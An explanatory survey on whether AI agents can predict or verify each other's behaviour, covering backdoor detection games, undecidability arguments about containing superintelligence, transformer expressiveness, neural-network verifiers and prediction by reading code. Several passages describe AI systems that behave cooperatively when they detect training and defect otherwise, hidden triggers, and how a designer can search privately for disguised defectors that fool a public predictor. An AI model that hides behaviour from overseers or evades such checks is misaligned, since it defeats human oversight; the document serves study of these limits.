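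A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is small enough compared with 1/d. Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender learns from random samples what a typical function in the class would return on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and compares the majority answer with the one the function actually gives. The samples rarely include an input on which the function has changed, so the majority answer is usually the original one. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, this defence is fast too.

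Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf that contains the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the questions. Suppose the original tree and the altered one each have at most 1,000 leaves and differ on at most one input in 2^60. In either tree, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. The trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least 60, because otherwise the trees would differ on more than one input in 2^60. The trigger is almost certainly less than 30 deep in the original, so it must be more than 30 deep in the altered tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes 30 or more questions deep.

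If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no such defence exists for polynomial-size circuits in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, some attacker can limit every fast defender to doing barely better than a coin toss. They don't know whether the same is true of circuits with only logarithmic depth.

Christiano and colleagues treat the game as an analogy for an AI system that behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. The analogy is imperfect, because such a system's triggers need not be random. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, though a trained network might well be hard to read in a looser sense. A defender would also have the training data and a record of the training process, which might be enough to find the trigger.

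A user can sometimes remove a model's hidden behaviour without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) relies on functions whose value at one input can be worked out from their values at others. If the correct answers follow a linear function f, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. The user can pick r at random, query the model on x + r and r instead of x, and subtract the answers. Each query is then a random input, so behaviour that affects only a tiny share of inputs will almost never appear, even if x is the trigger. The method also works when the correct answers are close to a polynomial. It is not yet known whether it extends to broader families of functions that are common in real-world data.

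## Does undecidability apply to AI systems that exist?

Several researchers have argued that undecidability makes AI systems unpredictable in principle, even for a reader who has all of a system's code and every number in its network. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI agent is a program.
2. Some programs cooperate, or harm people, and others don't, so these are non-trivial properties of behaviour.
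3. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program.
4. Therefore no method can decide, for AI agents in general, whether they will cooperate or do harm.

The conclusion follows only if "AI agents in general" includes enough programs to encode the halting problem. A class of programs that all stop within a known time can't encode it, so whether the argument applies to existing systems depends on what they can compute with the steps, memory and time they have.

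### A harmful version of the halting problem

The best-known version of the argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a paper that first appeared in 2016. They take any Turing machine T and input I, and build this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here `HarmHumans` is an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I. A program that could always tell whether another program will do harm would therefore solve the halting problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that the core of this argument isn't original and goes back to Rice.

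Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can write a control program that stops a superintelligent machine when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. They assume that such a machine can simulate any Turing machine and can receive any input a Turing machine could.

A machine's harmfulness can be decidable even if the machine can simulate every Turing machine. For example, a short proof shows that an interpreter that runs any program in isolation and prints the result never calls `HarmHumans`. This holds even though no method can always tell whether the interpreter will print anything. As with Rice's theorem, people may still be able to prove that a particular machine is safe. They can also write a control program that blocks whatever it can't verify. Like a sound test for cooperation, it errs only by stopping some harmless programs.

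### One pass through a network

Most current language models are *transformers*, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce the next one. They produce each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The number of operations in a pass depends on the length of the input but not on its content, so every pass ends.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how much a single pass can compute by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A small circuit can compute each part of a layer. Since the number of layers is fixed, joining these circuits gives one whose depth doesn't grow with the input's length. If the transformer's arithmetic has a fixed number of digits, the circuit needs only "and", "or" and "not" gates. Such circuits of reasonable size can't tell whether most of the bits in a long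 input are 1. If the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the circuits also need gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1.

A single pass is therefore much less powerful than a universal computer. Running it on a given input shows which token it produces.

### Letting the model use its own output

A language model runs in a loop that may never end. It adds each token it produces to its input and then runs again, usually until it produces a token that means "stop". The tokens it writes before its answer form a *chain of thought*.

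With unlimited output, some transformers can simulate any Turing machine. In the method Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, the list of tokens replaces the machine's tape. Each new token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along the tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all earlier moves to calculate that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

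The proofs differ in what they assume. A transformer uses *attention* to weight and combine information from earlier tokens. Deployed models use soft attention, which gives every token some weight, while many proofs use hard attention, which considers only the highest-scoring tokens. The *context window* is the number of tokens the model can consider. Two of the constructions below are from *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) and *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026). The other two are by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Jiang and colleagues.

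| Construction | Attention | What must grow for longer computations |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Digits of precision, and a window proportional to the number of steps |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Only the window, in proportion to the memory used |
| Jiang and colleagues | Soft | Digits of precision, and a window exponential in the number of steps |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Soft | Layers, width and (very slowly) precision, and a window proportional to the number of steps |

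Brösamle and Eckstein's construction comes closest to using the arithmetic of deployed models. They argue that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for it with context windows of up to about 10^38 tokens. But the construction needs a separate transformer for each time limit, and longer limits need slightly larger transformers.

Li and Wang keep the transformer's size fixed and treat the window as a queue that drops its oldest token whenever a new one arrives. The contents of a Turing machine's tape circulate through this queue. They prove that such transformers with a window of length s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. A model whose window can't grow therefore has only a fixed amount of memory.

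*Position* (2026), a paper on whether language models are Turing-complete (able to compute everything a Turing machine can), objects to proofs that enlarge the window or the precision for longer inputs. Such proofs show that some model works for each input length, not that one model works for all lengths. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. Such a transformer's codes for token positions eventually repeat, and rounding turns very small attention weights into zero, so it gives the same answer to some long inputs that should have different answers. Li and Wang's result is compatible with this because they use hard attention and adjust the position codes whenever the window grows.

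### Storage outside the model

A model with a fixed context window can still carry out long computations if it can store information outside it. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic language model that reads a limited number of tokens is equivalent to a finite automaton. He connects an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a read-write memory. With suitable prompts and no change to the model's weights, the model and memory together exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine.

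*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the software connecting Schuurmans's model to its memory does part of the computing. It reaches the same result without this help, using an unlimited chain of thought. Qiao and colleagues study agents that combine fixed-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools, and prove that for every Turing machine, some such agent computes the same thing.

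The argument from undecidability is strongest for agents that can write files and run code. If such an agent had unlimited storage and time, someone could ask it to run any program and cooperate once the program stops, so no general method could predict whether it will cooperate. But real agents have limited storage, and operators limit how many steps they may take. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore find out what an agent does by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. If the agent makes random choices, the random numbers can be treated as part of its input.

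Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run. He gives three questions for checking whether his impossibility theorems apply to a real system:

- Can the assistant submit code in a language that expresses every computation, with no fixed limit on running time?
- Do the rules concern what a program visibly does, as opposed to its text?
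- Must the gatekeeper back every rule with evidence that a machine can check?

Undecidability does not apply to an agent with a time limit. A different theorem applies, which concerns how long checking takes.

### Finite but out of reach

If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer running since the Big Bang at 10^18 inputs per second would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window, and a window that size allows about 10^1,280,000 inputs.

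These numbers matter less for a single match, because a player who has the opponent's model and knows exactly what it will read needs to run it on only one input. A player who wants to know whether the model would cooperate with everyone has far too many inputs to test one by one. That question is decidable for a model with a fixed window, because the number of possible inputs is finite, but answering it in practice requires a proof that covers many inputs at once.

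Long runs can also make a program hard to predict. A deterministic program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so after 2^m steps it has either stopped or started to repeat itself. For a gigabyte of memory, 2^m has about 2.4 billion digits.

The argument about HurriedSpoiler also shows that no shortcut can avoid such long runs in every case. Pérez-Acle uses a similar contrarian program to prove that any checker that always correctly determines whether a program takes a forbidden action within T steps must itself take about T steps on some short program.

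He applies this with T = 2^m to argue that "finite does not mean feasible". If the proof is meant to cover only programs with m bits of memory, it has a gap, because the contrarian may need more than m bits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that checking one fixed, finite system can be PSPACE-hard. That makes it at least as hard as working out the best score against an opponent with limited memory, so it is unlikely that any method is fast in every case.

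Pérez-Acle's limit on memory doesn't have this gap. A checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits itself, or slightly fewer if its own code is long. With much less, it would fit inside one of those programs, which could run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

### Opponents with more time

The contrarian argument holds for any time limit on the predictor. An opponent with a copy of the predictor and slightly more time can run the copy, see its forecast, and do the opposite.

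Pérez-Acle demonstrated this with eight checkers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. For each checker, he generated a contrarian program designed to defeat it. The checker that ran the program for the entire time limit was right at every limit. The other seven took shortcuts, such as running the program for half the time, searching its text for the forbidden operation or tossing a coin, and each was wrong about its own contrarian at every limit.

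An AI system can reliably do the opposite of what a predictor forecasts only if it can obtain the forecast before it acts. To reproduce the forecast, it needs the predictor's weights and the random numbers that the predictor will use. Contradicting the forecast must also be worth the effort, which is rarely the case in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Programs that nobody designed to defeat a checker are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% took the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, running each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of those that took the action. Running them for 64 steps missed two programs in the whole collection, and 128 steps missed none. He left out programs whose behaviour he couldn't establish, and random programs are very different from AI agents, so these rates don't carry over to agents.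 They do suggest that the difficulty comes mostly from programs written to defeat a checker.

### Systems that designers build to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can check every possible AI system, but argue that designers can avoid this problem by starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way, none of which needs a further check.

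Melo and colleagues most want to guarantee that an AI system halts. A network with a fixed number of layers finishes every pass, but they warn that loops can remove this guarantee. Software already cuts off a language model that never produces its stop token. However, a programmer can put the model inside another loop to make an agent, and this outer loop may run forever. They propose a counter for the whole system that eventually forces it into a final state it can't leave.

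Halting by itself doesn't make a system cooperative or safe, since DefectBot always halts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that halting makes the system's other properties decidable. Checking those properties may still be impossible in practice, because a network that reads L bits has 2^L possible inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest limiting a system to something like 2^80 steps instead of 2^1,000,000, and to about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each final state.

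They also propose a design that avoids having to check the network. A second program, the judge, examines every output and replaces any it rejects with a default that it accepts. If both programs always halt, the system passes the judge's test on every input, whatever the network contains. A player could add such a filter to a network to make its cooperation easy to prove, much as CertifiedBot's first two lines do for its secret code. When the aim is less clear-cut than cooperation, however, someone still has to write a judge that recognises harmful outputs, including those that are harmful only in combination.

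Restrictions of this kind are already in use. Pérez-Acle's examples include eBPF, whose verifier admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe, and Ethereum, which limits the computation in every transaction. A verifier that never admits an unsafe program must also reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that such a verifier must reject. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound verifier can never certify this program, so the program never takes the action and is therefore safe. It is only a fixed amount longer than the verifier.

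Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions for superintelligent machines. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as its input. The halting problem doesn't settle what a machine needs to be useful. A machine could use such a language for its internal calculations and still have to pass every action through a simple filter.

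Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a guarantee for one finite system isn't enough, because the system may run on other hardware or modify itself. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. The reason is that, for any Turing machine, one can write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. Confirming that the statement's negation holds in every finite structure would then confirm that the machine never halts. But the theorem covers finite structures of every size, of which there are infinitely many, so this reply brings back the unlimited case that Melo and colleagues excluded. A designer who fixes a maximum size has finitely many structures to consider, though possibly far too many to check.

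Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for many such rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change will preserve a given safety property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it doesn't rule out safety proofs for particular programs. Suppose a system can choose among ten actions, and a filter that it can't modify replaces one of them with a harmless default. A short proof guarantees that the system will never take that action, even if it keeps changing how it chooses among the other nine.

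## Which practical limits do AI systems meet when they predict each other?

An AI system can try to prove what another system will do, run a copy of it, or read its code and make an informed guess. Proofs currently cover only small networks or narrow ranges of inputs. A copy is useful only if it receives the same inputs as the original, and guesses are sometimes wrong.

### Proving what a network will do

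Most neural network verifiers, which are tools that prove things about neural networks, can handle *ReLU* neurons. These neurons add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier receives a network, a permitted range for each input and a property, and must determine whether any permitted input breaks the property. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

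The proof turns logical formulas into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar construction, which an annual competition for verifiers uses to produce test cases with known answers. Each input stands for a yes-or-no variable in the formula. One part of the network computes whether the formula is true, and another rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses becomes a network with 100 inputs, 700 hidden neurons and two outputs. A verifier that was fast on every network could quickly tell whether any such formula has a solution, which no known method can do.

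Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. Verifiers avoid listing them by calculating bounds on what each layer can output. Suppose x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes:

```
y1 = x1 + x2
y2 = x1 − x2
z  = y1 + y2
```

y1 and y2 lie between −2 and 2, and z equals 2·x1, so z never exceeds 2. A verifier that treats y1 and y2 as independent calculates only that z lies between −4 and 4, so it can't prove that z stays below 3. Better verifiers keep track of how each value depends on the original inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into two cases, for example by fixing one neuron as on or off, and calculate bounds for each. Every further round of splitting can double the work.

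Like DUPOC, a verifier that stops when its first bounds are inconclusive is sound but not complete. Splitting the problem into smaller cases makes the verifier complete, but takes exponential time in the worst case.

### What verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds per question. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them on a computer with a single graphics processor. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The questions about it involved changes to the image that ranged from altering one pixel to altering the whole image slightly.

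Transformers in the competition were mostly much smaller. One set of questions uses two image-processing transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Each question is whether changing every pixel value by at most 1/255 can change the network's answer. The team that proposed these questions kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Another set uses networks with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer components, but only five inputs can vary.

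A 94% success rate on these questions doesn't carry over to networks in general, because the teams chose questions to suit the tools and the time limits. One team ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six networks trained to make such proofs possible. Within the limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the tool failed to settle 2,994 of them, including 14% of those about one network.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. A player who relies on a faulty verifier loses DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

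Memory is another limit, though extra hardware helps. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which took about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or half as much on each of two. Splitting the work this way made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. A second method, which divides only the storage of the parameters, left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39%.

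Language models are larger still. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to test whether small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt can change the next token. For changes of one size, the method confirmed in 40% of cases that the token would stay the same. These results are strong evidence but not proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, which was chosen after a factor of 1.5 allowed some wrong confirmations.

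Even a perfect result of this kind would cover only one token after one prompt. A player has to predict what its opponent will do after the opponent has read a whole program and perhaps written thousands of tokens of reasoning. The model that Schuurmans connected to a memory has 540 billion parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

### Proofs about transformers in general

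In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask how hard it is to determine whether any input makes a transformer give a particular answer. They study encoders, which read a text and classify it without writing anything. A player could face this problem when checking whether any text makes the opponent defect.

| Transformers considered | Does any input produce the answer? |
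|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Inputs of any length, precision growing with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Inputs of at most n symbols | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Inputs of any length, fixed precision | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

*NEXPTIME* is the class of questions whose "yes" answers a program can check in exponential time. The third row has two entries because difficulty depends on how one measures the length of the question. A limit of a million symbols takes seven digits to write, so the same work is far larger relative to the digits than to the million symbols. Real models belong in the last two rows. The NEXPTIME results show, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that no method answers these questions in polynomial time for every transformer.

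Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that for fixed-precision transformers, such questions can require exponential memory. So can checking whether two transformers accept the same inputs, which a version of CliqueBot would have to do to recognise its copies by their behaviour. They also show that a transformer can be doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest finite automaton that accepts the same inputs. For a transformer of size 10, that could mean an automaton with 2^(2^10), or about 10^308, states. A player therefore can't rely on translating its opponent into an automaton and using Gilboa's fast method to find a best response.

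An approximate translation of a transformer into an automaton may be smaller than an exact one. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) approximate a one-layer transformer by an automaton that assigns a number to each text. Their method records the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^10 combinations if each part has at most one token, and 10^20 if each has at most two. They conclude that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a structure that a proof can exploit, such as all texts in a given format.

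### Proofs about ordinary code

Proofs are more practical when the opponent is an ordinary program, and language models can now help find them. The model generates a proof and a separate checker accepts or rejects it, so a wrong proof wastes time but doesn't make the test unsound. Duclaux and colleagues used language-model agents this way for most of their Lean code.

To prove something about a program, someone also has to translate its code into statements that the checker understands. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to do this for one narrow kind of software, which proves that Ethereum transactions ran correctly. The model writes a formal version of a piece of code, and a solver called Z3 checks it. The system's detection rate was 91.6% when it could repair its failed attempts. Without repairs, only 66.3%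 of its formal versions ran, and the detection rate was also 66.3%. The solver checks only what the model has written, so a translation that runs but misrepresents the code can still mislead a player.

Language models also let people build verifiers with less work. Two researchers using the coding agent Claude Code spent two months building the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,108 questions.

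A model that guesses well finds short proofs sooner, but some cooperative programs have no short proofs. Many AI agents are a large language model wrapped in a little ordinary code, and a proof about the code doesn't establish what the model will decide. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether programs written by language models can have machine-checkable proofs of safety.

### Running a copy

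If both players use the same language model, each already has a simulator of the other. A player can give the model the text that its opponent will read and see how the model responds. This takes about as much computation as the opponent's own decision, unless the opponent is also running copies of the model.

But the copy needs the opponent's full input. An operator may privately instruct the model to cooperate or to defect, and the player may not know which. An agent may also remember earlier conversations, read files or look something up just before it acts. To reproduce its decision, the player would have to give the copy the same memories, files and search results. The player would also have to simulate the results of actions that can't be carried out in a test, such as sending a payment.

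Even with the same input, the copy may act differently from the opponent, because language models usually pick each token at random from a list of likely ones. Running the copy many times shows how often it defects, but not what the opponent will do in this match. Always picking the most likely token removes this randomness, but the copy and the opponent can still differ. Ladner and colleagues note that two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same network because they round numbers or order operations differently. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

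The number of test runs a player needs depends on how rare a defection it wants to rule out. Suppose the opponent defects in one match in 1,000, independently each time. The probability of seeing no defection in n tests is 0.999^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 tests without a defection therefore rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence. The table gives the figures for other rates, along with the average payoff from cooperating with an opponent that defects that often:

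| Defection rate to rule out | Tests without a defection | Payoff from cooperating at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.97 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.997 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1.999997 |

With these payoffs, a player gains almost nothing by running more than a few dozen tests. If a player lost 10,000 points to a single betrayal instead of 1, a defection rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean losing 10 points per match on average, and even 3,000 tests without a defection wouldn't justify cooperating.

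The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real play. Suppose 1% of operators give the model instructions that make it always defect. A player that runs 3,000 tests with one harmless set of instructions will never see this behavior. It would have to sample about 300 sets from operators' actual instructions, which it may not have access to. The calculation also fails if the model can tell a test from a match or has a hidden trigger.

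### Reading the code

A language model can also read an opponent's program and predict what it will do without running it or proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model had to say whether each strategy would cooperate in all of the first ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked its answers by running the strategies.

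To check that models weren't relying on names and comments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments from all the programs and made two further versions. One hides the names of the strategies, and the other replaces every name in the code with a random string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Names kept | Strategy names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
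| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The small effect of replacing names suggests that the better models follow what the code does. They may still recognise well-known strategies from their training data, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge as a limitation. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model tested with and without it, and programs that use random numbers were harder to predict. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

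The task is also easier than predicting an opponent in a program game, because the strategies respond to past moves, not to the reader's code, and the question covers one very simple opponent. If a program halts quickly and doesn't randomise, running it is more reliable than guessing. Replacing names is far weaker than cryptographic obfuscation.

In an experiment where a language model wrote and revised programs over ten rounds, the programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The model still responded to its opponent, but mostly by revising its own program between rounds. Another language model judged that only 9.9% of the later programs ignored what the opponent had done.

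### Reading parameters instead of code

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with numbers. In their simplest model, player i chooses a number θ_i, the opponent j chooses θ_j, and i cooperates with this probability:

```
probability that i cooperates = σ(θ_i + γ · θ_j)
```

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at 0. The constant γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number slightly in the direction that raises its payoff.

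Suppose both numbers start near 0. If player i raises θ_i slightly, i becomes a little more likely to cooperate, and j's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so i's payoff changes in proportion to 3γ − 1. Both players therefore move towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3 and towards defection if it is below. Todorov and colleagues derive a threshold for every symmetric two-player, two-action game, and their simulations of four games closely match the derived thresholds.

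The threshold applies only to the first steps. Suppose γ is 0.5 and each player can choose any number from −3 to 3. If both choose 3, each cooperates about 99% of the time and gets 1.98. If one player switches to −3, it gets 2.27, because it cooperates only 18% of the time while its opponent still cooperates 82% of the time. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, even though γ is above the threshold. At γ = 1, both players always have the same probability of cooperating, so neither can gain by switching.

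Todorov and colleagues also add a small neural network to the formula and let training adjust how strongly behaviour responds to each number. Training led to cooperation when the response to the opponent started strong enough, but did not do so reliably when it started at zero.

In these experiments, the formula makes each player's behaviour depend on the opponent's number, which the player can't choose to ignore. No network inspects another. The results show how such a dependence would change incentives, but not how a system could work out an opponent's behaviour from billions of parameters.

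### Is approximate prediction enough?

With the payoffs used here, imperfect prediction can still encourage cooperation as long as the rates of the two kinds of error add up to less than 2/3. On code with all names replaced, o4-mini was wrong 15.8% of the time. If half of the programs were cooperators, its two error rates would add up to 31.6%, well below the limit. If only a fifth were cooperators and all the errors fell on them, it would wrongly reject 79% of cooperators, which is above the limit.

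Error rates measured on a fixed collection of programs are a poor guide to how well a predictor will do against an opponent who is looking for its errors. Suppose the predictor is a publicly available model that mistakes one disguised defector in 1,000 for a cooperator. A designer can test defectors on it in private before the match, and after 2,995 random attempts has a 95% chance of having found one that it misjudges. A designer who learns from each failure will probably need fewer attempts.

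Existing experiments are milder than this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some of their language models to deceive, and these models exploited cooperative opponents only moderately. Both sides could rewrite their programs after each round, so a trick that worked once might fail the next time. The deceivers also could not practise on their opponents thousands of times in private.

Approximate prediction therefore seems good enough when players meet repeatedly, can change their programs and lose little from one betrayal. In a single match with high stakes, an opponent needs to find only one error. Keeping the reader's instructions secret makes the search harder, though attacks that work on one version of a reader may work on another. For ordinary code, it is safer to use the language model to predict how the opponent cooperates and propose a proof, and to cooperate only if a checker accepts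 the proof. When the opponent is itself a large language model, no current verifier can supply that proof, so the player has to limit what it can lose in any one match.
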